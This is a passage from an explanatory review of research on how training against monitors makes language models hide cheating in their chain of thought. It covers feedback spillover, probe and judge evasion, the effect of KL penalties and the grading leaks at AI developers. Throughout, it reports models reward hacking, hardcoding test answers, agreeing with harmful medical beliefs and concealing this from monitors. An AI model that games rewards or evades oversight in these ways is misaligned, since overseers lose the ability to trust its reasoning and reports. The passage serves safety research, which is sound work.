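Korbak and colleagues described why penalising only the answer looked safe. Ungraded reasoning can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. They compared this reasoning to the network's internal activity, which developers don't grade either. But training still changes that activity a great deal, because the activity affects the result.

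They also noted that in most systems the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good could put some pressure on the reasoning as well. They did not estimate how much.

In July 2025, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues showed in small experiments that penalising a model's output can also change its chain of thought, even when the chain of thought isn't graded. They named this effect feedback spillover in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. In November, largely the same group derived the effect from the training algorithm and tested two remedies in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025).

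### Two routes from the answer to the reasoning

Suppose a model receives a prompt *q*, writes reasoning *c* and then writes an output *o*. It gives the reasoning a probability p(c | q). It gives the output a probability p(o | q, c), which depends on the reasoning as well as the prompt. The grader looks only at the output and returns a reward *R*. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest RL algorithms, the attempt then moves the weights in the direction

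*R × [ ∇ log p(c | q) + ∇ log p(o | q, c) ]*

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which changing the weights raises the quantity after it fastest. The first term in the brackets makes this reasoning more likely in future, and the second makes this output more likely after this reasoning. The reward multiplies both terms, so a model can learn to reason even when nobody grades its reasoning, because whatever it wrote before a good answer becomes more common.

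Now let the reward be a task reward *T* minus a penalty *P* for something in the output. With g(c) and g(o) as short names for the two terms in the brackets, the update has four parts:

*T g(c) + T g(o) − P g(o) − P g(c)*

The terms with *T* train the model to solve the task. The term −P g(o) makes penalised outputs less likely, as the developer intended. The term −P g(c) also makes the reasoning before a penalised output less likely, although the grader never read that reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover, because the model writes its output conditional on its reasoning.

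This part averages to zero if the reasoning doesn't affect the penalty. It usually does, because a model that has just written about a cheat is more likely to mention it in its output. Suppose a model always earns a task reward of 1 by copying the answer from a file, and loses 0.5 if its output mentions the file. The output mentions the file 80% of the time when the reasoning does, and 20% of the time when the reasoning doesn't. The average reward is then 0.6 when the reasoning mentions the file and 0.9 when it doesn't, so training makes the model less likely to mention the file in its reasoning.

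The pressure lasts only while the model keeps incurring the penalty. If the model quickly learned to leave the file out of its answers, regardless of what it had written in its reasoning, *P* would fall to zero and the reasoning could stay open. The model learns to omit the file and to hide its reasoning in the same training run, so the result depends partly on which it learns faster.

Removing −P g(c) from the update would not fully protect the reasoning, because g(c) and g(o) are changes to the same weights. Take a small step of size η (eta) that uses only −P g(o). The log probability of any reasoning text *c′* then changes by approximately

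*−η × P × [ g(c′) · g(o) ]*

The dot means multiplying the two directions weight by weight and adding up the results. The sum is positive if the changes that make the output more likely also tend to make the reasoning more likely. This would happen, for example, if the model used the same weights to write "I read the file" in both places. Penalising the sentence in the output then makes it rarer in the reasoning too. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover, after the model's parameters, or weights. If separate models write the reasoning and the output, they share no weights, so the sum is zero.

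In a comment on the July note, Tomek Korbak wrote that he expected spillover to shrink in larger models and with more reasoning training. That seems plausible for parametric spillover, since such models may treat reasoning and answers as different kinds of text. It is less obvious for conditional spillover, which only requires the answer to depend on the reasoning. According to the formula, conditional spillover should be strongest in a model whose answers faithfully report its reasoning.

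### The July experiments

lukemarks and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on text puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, and each use of the word "detector" in its answer cost some reward, up to a cap. In some runs the word disappeared from the reasoning as well.

In their other environment, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones, then submit its answer to a checking program through a terminal. The researchers had added a random number to the correct answer, so an honest solution always failed. To pass, the model had to cheat by copying the stored answer from the program's file or by changing the program.

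The file stored the answer under the name "ground truth". When the researchers penalised that phrase in the output, it almost vanished from the reasoning too, and the model passed as often as before. The model typically wrote "the answer" instead. A person could still see what it was doing, so the substitution resembles the synonyms that Skaf and colleagues had found. Korbak pointed out that training might also have this effect on the reasoning by making one word less likely everywhere, which wouldn't work for more complicated kinds of hiding.

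The researchers therefore replaced the word penalty with a language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which checked whether the model mentioned reading the file. They gave the judge only the short explanation that came with each command, not the command or the reasoning. Early in training, the model openly mentioned the stored answer in its reasoning. Later, it worked through the puzzle again in its reasoning without mentioning the file. In most attempts, it also wrote in its explanations that it couldn't see the program's code, even though it read that code in the same turn.

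The judge's average score for such talk in the reasoning was about 0.32 without the penalty and 0.13 with it. With the penalty, 83% of attempts passed, compared with 94% without it.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind listed several reasons for caution. The cheat was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning. The experiment used only one task, and the model could not earn any task reward without cheating. The researchers had designed the penalty to cause hiding, since they showed the judge everything in the output except the command that revealed the cheat. The lower pass rate might mean that rewards for hiding are not competitive, or that the penalty had reduced some of the bad behaviour.

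Luke Marks accepted the caveats but partly answered the point about the pass rate. In a single run four times as long, the score for the reasoning fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, so hiding may lower the pass rate less with more training. He also reported that the penalised words were the first the team had tried, though he had needed several versions of the judge's instructions before the penalty worked properly.

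### Three environments

The November paper used larger models in some tests and averaged every result over ten runs. Drori and colleagues measured spillover by applying the output check to the reasoning, but they never trained on that result. They counted spillover when the check stopped finding anything in the reasoning and the model still earned its reward.

In the terminal environment, Qwen3-8B again had to read the answer from the checking program. The researchers penalised either the word "verifier" (their name for the program) or anything that a language model judged to be talk of reading its code.

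In the second environment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The usual method is to write out the expanded derivative first, and the researchers penalised that expression in the output. The prompt included examples of the product rule, which avoids the expression, but the model did not use this method before training.

In the third, Qwen3-4B answered questions for which the researchers had chosen the "correct" answer at random. The prompt included a hint that revealed this answer, such as a remark that a professor had named it. The penalty applied when the output mentioned the hint.

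The table gives approximate results. The reward column is the task reward plus the (negative) penalty, so it isn't a success rate.

| Penalised in the output | Reward, penalty only | Found in reasoning, penalty only | Reward, both remedies | Found in reasoning, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "verifier" | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 85% |
| Talk of reading the code | 0.45 | 6% | 0.53 | 21% |
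| The expanded derivative | High | Near 0% | 1.0 | 26% |
| Mention of the hint | High | Low | Near 0 | About the same as without a penalty |

With the language-model judge, the penalty cut detection in the reasoning by about two-thirds, from 17%. Even without any penalty, the monitor would have missed most of the cheating.

The derivative result shows that a penalty on the answer can change how a model works through a problem, but it does not show hiding. The researchers penalised writing an expression, so if the expression is missing from the reasoning, the model has stopped the penalised behaviour. When a reader raised this objection, one of the researchers agreed that the result was not an example of obfuscation. In the hint environment, by contrast, the model could score well only by using the hint, so its failure to mention the hint was obfuscation.

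None of these environments required the model to write down what it left out. It could copy a number from a file or a hint without discussing where the number came from. Drori and colleagues therefore see no conflict with earlier findings that models rarely hide reasoning they need. They observed omission, along with some reasoning that named one method when the model had clearly used another.

Their strongest claim is that training only on outputs "is not a viable strategy" for avoiding obfuscation. In every environment, whenever the task reward rose and the check found less in the output, it also found less in the reasoning. They got this result without having to adjust the environments. This is good evidence that spillover is common in small Qwen models when the penalty is for something that isn't needed for the reasoning. It is still unknown whether spillover is as strong in frontier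 models, and they recommended that developers test this.

### Separate models and split updates

Each remedy blocks one of the two routes.

The first is to use separate models. One model, the "mind", writes the reasoning, and another, the "face", reads it and writes the answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, had proposed the idea earlier. Training the face to produce acceptable answers does not change the mind's weights, so there is no parametric spillover. But if the mind's reward still includes the penalty, the mind can learn to write reasoning that leads the face to an innocent answer.

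In the July experiments, using two models helped only some of the time. With the "ground truth" penalty, for example, the phrase became more common in the reasoning in five of ten runs. The researchers took this incomplete protection as some evidence that conditional spillover was also occurring.

The second remedy, reward targeting, removes that route by dropping −P g(c) from the update:

*T g(c) + (T − P) g(o)*

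The reasoning now gets credit only for solving the task, while the output gets credit for both solving the task and avoiding the penalty. But if one model writes both, training the output can still change the reasoning, because they share the same weights.

In the terminal environment, using both remedies brought detection in the reasoning back to at least the level seen without a penalty, and the reward stayed as high as before or rose slightly. In the derivative environment, the remedies restored most of the missing expressions without lowering the reward.

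The two remedies failed in the hint environment. Together they kept the hint visible in the reasoning, but the training reward fell almost to zero. Each remedy alone kept more of the reward but gave less protection. Because the reward combines the task score with the penalty, a value near zero could mean that the model stopped answering correctly, or that it answered correctly but kept mentioning the hint. A developer would be reluctant to accept either result.

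Running two models also takes more memory and computation, because both sets of weights have to stay in memory and the face has to process all of the reasoning before it can write. One of the researchers put the upper limit at twice the normal computation, and their own unoptimised runs took about 30% longer. A smaller face might be enough, since its job is easier. Kokotajlo thought companies might accept the extra memory and computation, because they already seemed to be using a second model to summarise the reasoning for users.

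Reward targeting needs fewer resources, but the developer must be able to split the reward into a task part and a penalty part, and many rewards can't be split this way. For instance, a preference model trained on people's judgements may give a single score that mixes an answer's correctness with its appearance, so there is no separate *P* to remove. A later repair method, in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), also splits the update, applying one training signal only to the reasoning and another only to the output.

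### Hiding on tasks outside the training

A penalty in one environment would matter less if its effects stayed there. Skaf and colleagues had found that a model trained to replace some names also replaced others, but only within one kind of question. Early in 2026, *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks*, by Mitrani Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues, tested for transfer between different kinds of cheating.

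They used four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with extra information that the model was told to ignore, but training rewarded the answer that this information favoured:

- In the leaked-score task, the prompt revealed a grader's scores, which favoured a wrong answer.
- In the flattery task, the user stated a belief before asking the question, and agreeing with it earned the reward.
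- In the code task, the prompt revealed a narrow set of tests that an incorrect program would pass.
- In the moral task, a corrupt choice benefited the user.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three of these tasks at a time and tested them on the fourth, rotating the held-out task and using four random seeds. They also mixed in 800 ordinary exam questions to keep the models' behaviour from drifting too far. In a fifth task, which never appeared in training, a user expressed a false medical belief, and agreeing with it could cause direct harm.

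A language model overseer penalised text that revealed the cheating. In some runs the penalty applied to the reasoning, and in others only to the model's final summary for the user. The penalty on summaries was stricter because developers usually put more pressure on what users see.

When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models cheated at close to the maximum rate on the training tasks, while the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. In the runs the researchers plotted, cheating also rose on the held-out task and the medical task as training went on, and the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, although training had never penalised them for discussing those tasks.

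Penalising only the summary had the same effect. In one medical example, a user favoured treating a burn with essential oils. The model wrote as though unsure about basic first aid, then chose the answer the user wanted. Training had not penalised its reasoning, and none of the training questions were about medicine or rewarded agreement with a user.

The hidden reasoning came in three styles. Some showed exaggerated confusion and ended in an apparently random guess. Some was vacuous, such as remarks about the question's grammar. The rest looked like a normal attempt at the problem but kept arriving at the rewarded answer. A reader who knows the correct answers could become suspicious of all three. Without that knowledge, normal-looking reasoning that ends in a wrong answer is hard to tell from an honest mistake.

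In training, the extra information always sat between the same two tags, so the models might have learned only to avoid mentioning anything between them. To check this, the researchers wrote the information into the question as ordinary prose. The hiding still transferred, but less strongly and less evenly. For Qwen3-8B with penalised reasoning, it transferred when the held-out task was code or leaked scores but not when it was flattery, and the moral task gave a divergent result. This suggests that the model had learned something about the content of cheating, though the tags probably helped.

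The evidence is weaker than the main graphs suggest. The researchers chose the clearest of the four runs for these graphs, so they show that transfer can happen but not how often. The researchers tested only one family of small models. The cheating also did not require written reasoning, since a model can pick the option that a user prefers without working anything out. The researchers left open whether hiding would transfer to misbehaviour that does require written reasoning.

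Still, developers routinely use output penalties to train helpful and harmless answers while leaving the reasoning ungraded, so the conditions for spillover may already exist in production. In spring 2026, some developers found that they had accidentally graded the reasoning too.

### Output rewards without a penalty

These experiments all penalised the model for revealing something. Ordinary training that rewards correct answers seems less harmful, at least at first. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes earlier findings that when a model is rewarded only for answers that software can check, its reasoning often becomes easier to monitor early in training. With longer training, the improvement often levels off or reverses.

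In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt trained three open-weight models on output rewards that contradicted the prompt, with no penalty for admitting it. One reward favoured answers that exceeded the stated word limit. Another, for judging pairs of equally good responses, was highest when the model preferred the response from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude. The third favoured programs that passed some tests but failed others. They also trained control models on rewards that matched the prompt.

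The models trained on the flawed rewards cheated 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. In the word-limit task, models wrote answers up to three times too long after reasoning mostly about how to stay within the limit. In some of the programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". A stronger monitor did only slightly better, and no better on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

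Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reason mainly about what the prompt asks for while still learning to do whatever earns the reward. In the word-limit task, the reasoning often listed many topics to cover. When the researchers gave this reasoning to a model never trained on the task, that model went over the limit about as often as with reasoning that stated the cheat openly. The list of topics was enough to produce a long answer, although it didn't look like a plan to cheat.

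Reward targeting would not help here, because it only stops a penalty from updating the reasoning, and this training had no penalty. The gap between the reasoning and the behaviour came from the task reward.

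## Late 2025 to autumn 2026: when training against a monitor yields honesty and when it yields hiding

By late 2025, training against a monitor had produced mixed results. OpenAI's model hid its cheating, but most of the final coin-flip runs and Roger's maths model never learned a working secret code. In other experiments, the model became honest. Over the following year, researchers tried to work out which features of a training run determine the outcome.

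### Rewards that conflict

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, proposed a way to predict, before training starts, whether a model will learn to hide its reasoning. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the final output, such as a reward for passing tests, and a part that depends only on the reasoning text, such as a monitor's penalty. The output part shapes the model's computation, because the model has to do the right work to get a good result, while the reasoning part shapes only the words. Their prediction depends on whether the model can write text that scores well and still describes the computation it needs.

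| Relation between the rewards | Example of a reward on the reasoning | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict: high-scoring text cannot describe the computation that earns the output reward | A penalty for mentioning cheating, where cheating is how the model passes the tests | Falls |
| Orthogonal: some high-scoring text does describe it | A reward for writing in capital letters | No change |
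| Aligned: writing high-scoring text pushes the model towards the computation that earns the output reward | A reward for logically sound steps | Improves |

The capital-letters reward is harmless because the model can still announce, in capitals, that it is about to cheat.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, the model put a backdoor (a deliberate hidden flaw) into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other two kinds. Under the theory, aligned rewards should improve monitorability, not just keep it high, so the results support that prediction slightly less well.

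One of the conflicting rewards was an ordinary length penalty. On the coin-flip task, it forced the model to abbreviate its reasoning until readers couldn't be sure what it was about. A conflict can therefore arise without a monitor. Models were also much harder to train with the conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier models never learned to hide anything.

The account fits the multiplication runs by Skaf and colleagues fairly well, since readable synonyms were still available. It fits the coin-flip runs less well, because the model could have written "obverse" instead of "heads" but mostly chose single letters.

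A developer would also struggle to apply the account in advance, because it requires knowing which computation earns the output reward. If the tests are sound, a penalty for talk of cheating doesn't conflict with the output reward, since honest reasoning scores well on the tests and avoids the penalty. The conflict arises when the tests have a loophole that earns more reward than honest work, but developers often don't know about the loophole and would probably fix it if they did.

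Reasoning can be hard to monitor even when the two parts of the reward don't conflict. Yan and Hewitt placed no reward on the reasoning, but flawed output rewards still made it hard to monitor. Through feedback spillover, a penalty on the output can also change the reasoning, so the two parts of the reward don't have separate effects.

Training may make a model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor just by changing how good the model is at the task. *Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore controlled for accuracy when comparing training incentives. Zhou and Tao report that adversarial incentives, which work against the monitor, still reduced monitorability. According to Anwar and colleagues, the opposite incentive, directly rewarding the model when the monitor judged it correctly, gave limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a yes-or-no reward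 gives the model little information about how its reasoning should change.

### Probes that read internal activity

A monitor can also be an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, published by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues in February 2026, used such a probe in training.

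Their coding environment, which Zhou and Tao later adapted, has basic Python problems on which a model can cheat by hardcoding the visible test's expected answer.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *HACKTRACE* that the probe read the model's activity after an added exchange, which asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and supplied the answer "Yes". The probe's score then reduced the reward.

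Taufeeque and colleagues varied the KL penalty and the penalty for a high probe score, and got both honest and obfuscating models. The strength of the detector also affected the result. According to Zhou and Tao, cheating and evasion were common when the KL penalty was very weak, and honesty appeared when both penalties were high enough. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, summarise the result slightly differently, saying that a high enough level of either penalty was sufficient. Other work has found that training can defeat activation monitors without changing the model's behaviour.

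*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes two ways a model can evade a probe, semantic evasion and representation evasion. In semantic evasion, the model writes the kind of text that the probe already misjudged before training. In representation evasion, the model's internal activity shifts, so text that used to trigger the probe no longer does. Researchers can measure this shift by running the same text through the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. Wong and colleagues consider representation evasion more worrying because it might also break other tools that read internal activity, with no obvious sign in the text.

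There is a mathematical reason to expect ordinary RL to favour semantic evasion. Let *P* be the probe's penalty on an attempt *y*, and p(y) the probability that the model writes that attempt. The direction in which changing the weights raises the average penalty fastest is

*average of [ P × ∇ log p(y) ] + average of [ ∇P ]*

The first term changes how often the model writes each attempt, and the second changes the internal activity behind an attempt it would have written anyway. Ordinary RL uses only the first term, because it treats each penalty as a fixed number. A developer can add the second by training directly through the probe, but this directly pushes the model to disguise its activity.

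Wong and colleagues nevertheless found representation evasion with ordinary reward penalties, and they present this as contradicting the Atlas. In their runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model first cheated by semantic evasion, and its internal activity shifted only after cheating had become dominant. The formula does not rule this out, because every update that changes the model's wording also changes its internal activity as a side effect. The two studies also used different environments, and Wong and colleagues count the Atlas among the earlier work that needed prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to get the model to cheat.

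### What the KL penalty does

Two of the Atlas's researchers, Cundy and Gleave, had already studied the KL penalty in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They gave Llama models a set of facts, usually including an awkward one, and a question about it. Each question had a truthful response and a deceptive one. The researchers used a probe to flag suspected lies while labelling this data, and the labels then determined what training rewarded. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

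The quantity that training maximised was

*reward − β × KL divergence*

where β (beta) is the weight of the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting version. For each output the new model writes, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over outputs.

If training could find the ideal solution, the new probability of each output would be proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). The odds of one behaviour against another would therefore be multiplied by e^(difference in reward/β). An undetected lie earns 1 more reward than the truth. Suppose the starting model tells one such lie for every million truthful answers.

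| β | Growth in the odds | Undetected lies after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 times | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 99.8% |
| 0.0001 | Practically unlimited | Practically 100% |

The starting rate is invented, and real training stops well short of the ideal. But the example shows why a modest change in β can take a model from mostly honest to almost entirely deceptive. It also shows that the penalty protects honesty only if the model was honest to begin with, because it holds back behaviour that was rare in the starting model.

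Cundy and Gleave saw this kind of change when their detector caught about 70% of lies. With β below 0.05, about 90% of the model's responses were undetected lies. As β rose, the rate of deception fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model, which learned to predict the labels, did not pick up on the undetected lies because there were so few of them.

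The result at 70% makes sense because the model can learn which lies the detector misses and tell only those. Its average reward for lying is then close to 2, compared with 1 for telling the truth. If the detector missed lies at random, the average reward for lying would be 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.7 = −0.1, and lying would bring a higher reward than telling the truth only if the detector caught less than a third of lies.

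To learn this, the model has to try different responses and see which are rewarded. Cundy and Gleave also used DPO, which trains the model on fixed pairs of responses instead of ones it generates during training. Deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model had little chance to discover which lies worked.

The KL penalty has failed elsewhere. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama model learned to exploit the weaknesses of the judge that scored its answers, at every KL weight from 0 to 0.1. Developers may also be reluctant to use a strong KL penalty because it limits how much a model can learn. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models have been using ever lower KL weights.

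β is also hard to compare between models, because the same value lets models of different sizes diverge by different amounts. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore adjusted it continuously to hold the divergence at 0.15. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. This is encouraging, since most of the other experiments used models near the small end of that range. But their detector only influenced the labels and never scored the model during RL. Detectors trained on a different dataset also raised many more false alarms, with some flagging over 30% of truthful responses.

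### How large the penalty has to be

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of the size of the monitor's penalty. They gave Qwen3-8B competitive programming problems and up to three turns to solve each one. The prompt said that printing the expected outputs of the examples counted as success, so the model readily learned to cheat. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty of λ times a probe's score between 0 and 1.

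A cheat that the probe fully detects earns 1 − λ, and an honest attempt that fails earns 0. If λ is below 1, a model therefore earns more by getting caught cheating than by trying honestly and failing. This matters a lot on hard problems, where honest attempts often fail.

Jiang and colleagues compared their probe, which reads the model's internal activity while it writes code, with one that uses the honesty question from the Atlas. The table shows what share of passing solutions to new problems used a cheat, when training had included some problems that could be passed only by cheating.

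| λ | Code-writing probe | Honesty-question probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no monitor) | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% |

Honest solutions also became more common, so the model had not merely stopped passing. They made up 27% to 33% of all attempts in the runs with λ at 2 or 10, compared with 5% to 8% without a monitor.

At λ = 10, lowering the KL weight β from 0.1 to 0.0001 made little difference, and cheating stayed below 5% with either probe. This supports the reading of the Atlas that a large enough monitor penalty can work without a strong KL penalty, at least over runs of 120 steps. Monitors that look similar at first can produce different results with longer training. At λ = 1, cheating had fallen to zero with the code-writing probe by steps 260 to 360, but was still 51% with the honesty-question probe.

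A very large penalty can cause other problems. Wong and colleagues found that models cheated less when the monitor's penalty was large relative to the rest of the reward early in training, but their internal activity also shifted more to evade the probe, though this correlation was weak. In one setting, where the penalty rose with the monitor's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers. When penalties were light or rare, the models learned to cheat without evading the monitor, because cheating still increased their reward.

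Wong and colleagues also tried leaving flagged attempts out of training instead of penalising them. With probes, this completely prevented the shift in internal activity, but models could still cheat by writing text that the probe misclassified. The method had no benefit with language-model judges.

Cheating was also less common on easier programming problems, where 60% of runs without a monitor ended in cheating, compared with all runs on hard problems. A model that can often solve a problem honestly has less to gain from the loophole.

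### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

Developers usually test a monitor before training against it. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of cheating attempts the monitor catches against the share of honest ones it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen cheating attempt higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

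Suppose a monitor scores two cheating attempts at 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones at 0.5 and 0.1. The cheating attempt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

This number applies to a fixed set of attempts, and training changes the attempts. Jiang and colleagues penalised a model using a detector based on word frequencies, which had an AUROC of 0.96. By step 240 the AUROC had fallen to 0.14, so the detector usually rated cheating as less suspicious than honest work. Cheating had returned and made up 46% of the passing attempts in training. A probe kept out of the reward still flagged 96% of these cheats. Another detector, which also used the structure of the code, remained effective over the same 240 steps, perhaps because a model can change its wording more easily than the structure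 of a cheat.

Wong and colleagues tested more directly whether the kind of mistakes a monitor makes matters more than the number. They built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so the errors followed no pattern that a model could learn to exploit. The artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

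They also worked out the incentives for the version with 90% accuracy. In their environment, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag subtracted 3. A cheat therefore earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and earned about 1.25 on average after allowing for false alarms. With a real monitor of the same accuracy, a model that learns to cheat only in ways the monitor misses can earn up to 3.5.

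Several language-model judges performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once models trained against them. Models often fooled a judge by adding explanations that made the cheat look legitimate. These explanations also fooled judges not used in training. Accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in the reward and by 30% to 34% for three others, so a second judge is only a partial check on the first.

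Wong and colleagues then combined several changes, including more sensitive thresholds, easier problems and either using a stronger judge or excluding flagged attempts. In a medical chat environment, where models learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, the combined changes reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In an environment where models padded biographies with invented facts, the improved judge also worked, but the improved probe reduced the behaviour by only 9 percentage points. None of their methods fully removed cheating without some loss of performance.

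### The same score for different behaviour

In October 2026, Zhou and Tao showed that a monitor's score during training can be just as misleading as its accuracy beforehand. Their training runs had the same score but different rates of cheating. They first tested four monitors on 256 attempts, half of them cheating, from a model that had trained without a monitor. A language-model judge failed with an AUROC of 0.505. It rated nearly everything as suspicious, giving cheating attempts an average score of 0.96 and honest ones 0.95. The other three monitors passed, and Zhou and Tao trained three models against each.

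One of the three was an activation probe. The other two estimated how early the model had settled on its answer. For these, the researchers cut off the reasoning partway through, had the model answer immediately four times, and counted how many of the answers matched the program it eventually wrote. One version did this at five points in the reasoning, and the other, which took less compute, did it only once, a quarter of the way through.

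| Monitor in the reward | AUROC before training | Typical score after training | Share of attempts that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.78 | About a billionth | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Early answer, five points | 0.75 | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early answer, one point | 0.73 | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

The probe failed because it read the model's activity at the wrong position. Zhou and Tao had fitted and tested it on activity at the end of the program. During training, the software they had adapted from the Atlas first added the honesty question and its answer, and the probe read the activity after them. There, its score was practically zero from the first recorded step. The model received almost no penalty whatever it did, so these runs resembled training without a monitor, which produced 98% cheating. They provide little evidence about whether a properly placed probe would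 have worked.

The monitors that saw only part of the reasoning did affect training, but although the typical score was zero across those six runs, cheating rates ranged from 9% to 94%. In some runs the model filled the early part of its reasoning with general remarks about planning and then cheated as before. In one of these runs, all 128 sampled attempts opened in much the same way, and 119 of the 120 that cheated wrote the visible test's answer into the program.

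The penalty made a low score easy to reach. It applied only to attempts that settled on an answer earlier than the average of their group of eight. It therefore always pushed models to settle later but set no fixed target, and a group whose attempts all settled equally early received no penalty. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this partly explains the zeros. It doesn't explain why models that cheated rarely and models that cheated almost always ended up with the same score.

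Other readings of the same runs did not help much. With the one-point monitor, the average score was 0.02 in the run that cheated most and 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two, the reverse of the desired order. Zhou and Tao also applied the probe again at the end of the program, where it had passed its original test. Its average score there was 0.25 for a run with 88% cheating and 0.54 for a run with 16%.

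Running the programs on tests that played no part in the reward did separate the runs. In the three runs with little cheating, 70% to 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the held-back ones. In the other runs, at most 3% did. Zhou and Tao also read 90 failed programs from the three better runs and judged 88 to be real attempts at a general solution, so those models had not avoided cheating by giving up. A model may have learned to satisfy any score included in its reward, so finding out whether it did so honestly requires checking the behaviour itself.

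The experiment was small, with one 8-billion-parameter model, one kind of problem and three seeds per monitor, all at the very weak KL penalty where the Atlas had found evasion to be common. Three runs are enough to show that both outcomes can occur under the same settings, but not to rank the monitors. Even if one monitor had failed in all three runs and another in none, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The better runs might also have worsened with more training, since one of the others started cheating almost constantly only at step 96 of 120. There were also only two held-back tests per problem, and a program that hardcodes enough cases could pass them.

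## Spring 2026: developers find they had graded reasoning by accident

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some of their graders had read reasoning that the companies meant to keep out of the reward. The mistakes affected several released models, and it was hard to tell afterwards whether those models had learned to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt list such leaks as a threat to monitorability, alongside deliberate training against monitors, feedback spillover, and models that reason without writing text.

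### The decision to leave reasoning ungraded

Anthropic did not always have this policy. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and the earlier Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It had no strict rule against such pressure, but had moved away from the practice with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely somewhat more on the models' reasoning in later safety assessments.

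METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked Anthropic how much pressure training had put on model reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, then looked further and found that it might not have been negligible. Anthropic blamed its first answer on internal miscommunication and revised parts of its report.

The answer mattered because Anthropic was using the lack of incriminating reasoning as evidence of safety. It argued that Opus 4 could not hide a deceptive motive without planning how, and that the planning would show up in its reasoning. METR replied that keeping quiet about a motive might take no planning, because RL could teach it as a habit.

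Anthropic and METR also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence on reward hacking. During training, mentions of reward hacking in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as hacks detected in its code. Anthropic expected mentions to fall faster if the model was learning to hide, but METR thought it was unclear which rate to expect.

By December 2025, the practice of not training on the chain of thought was firm enough for Anthropic (2025) to add a paragraph about it to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic wrote there that it had continued to follow this practice.

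A later experiment illustrates the benefit of keeping a monitor separate from training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how researchers took records of reward hacking that a monitor reliably caught and had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. When the model had one try, none of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. When it was allowed up to 50 edits and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% fell below it. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hard, because the company doesn't train against this monitor. However, a monitor used in the reward does give a model repeated feedback, though only as a score.

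### How a grader comes to see the reasoning

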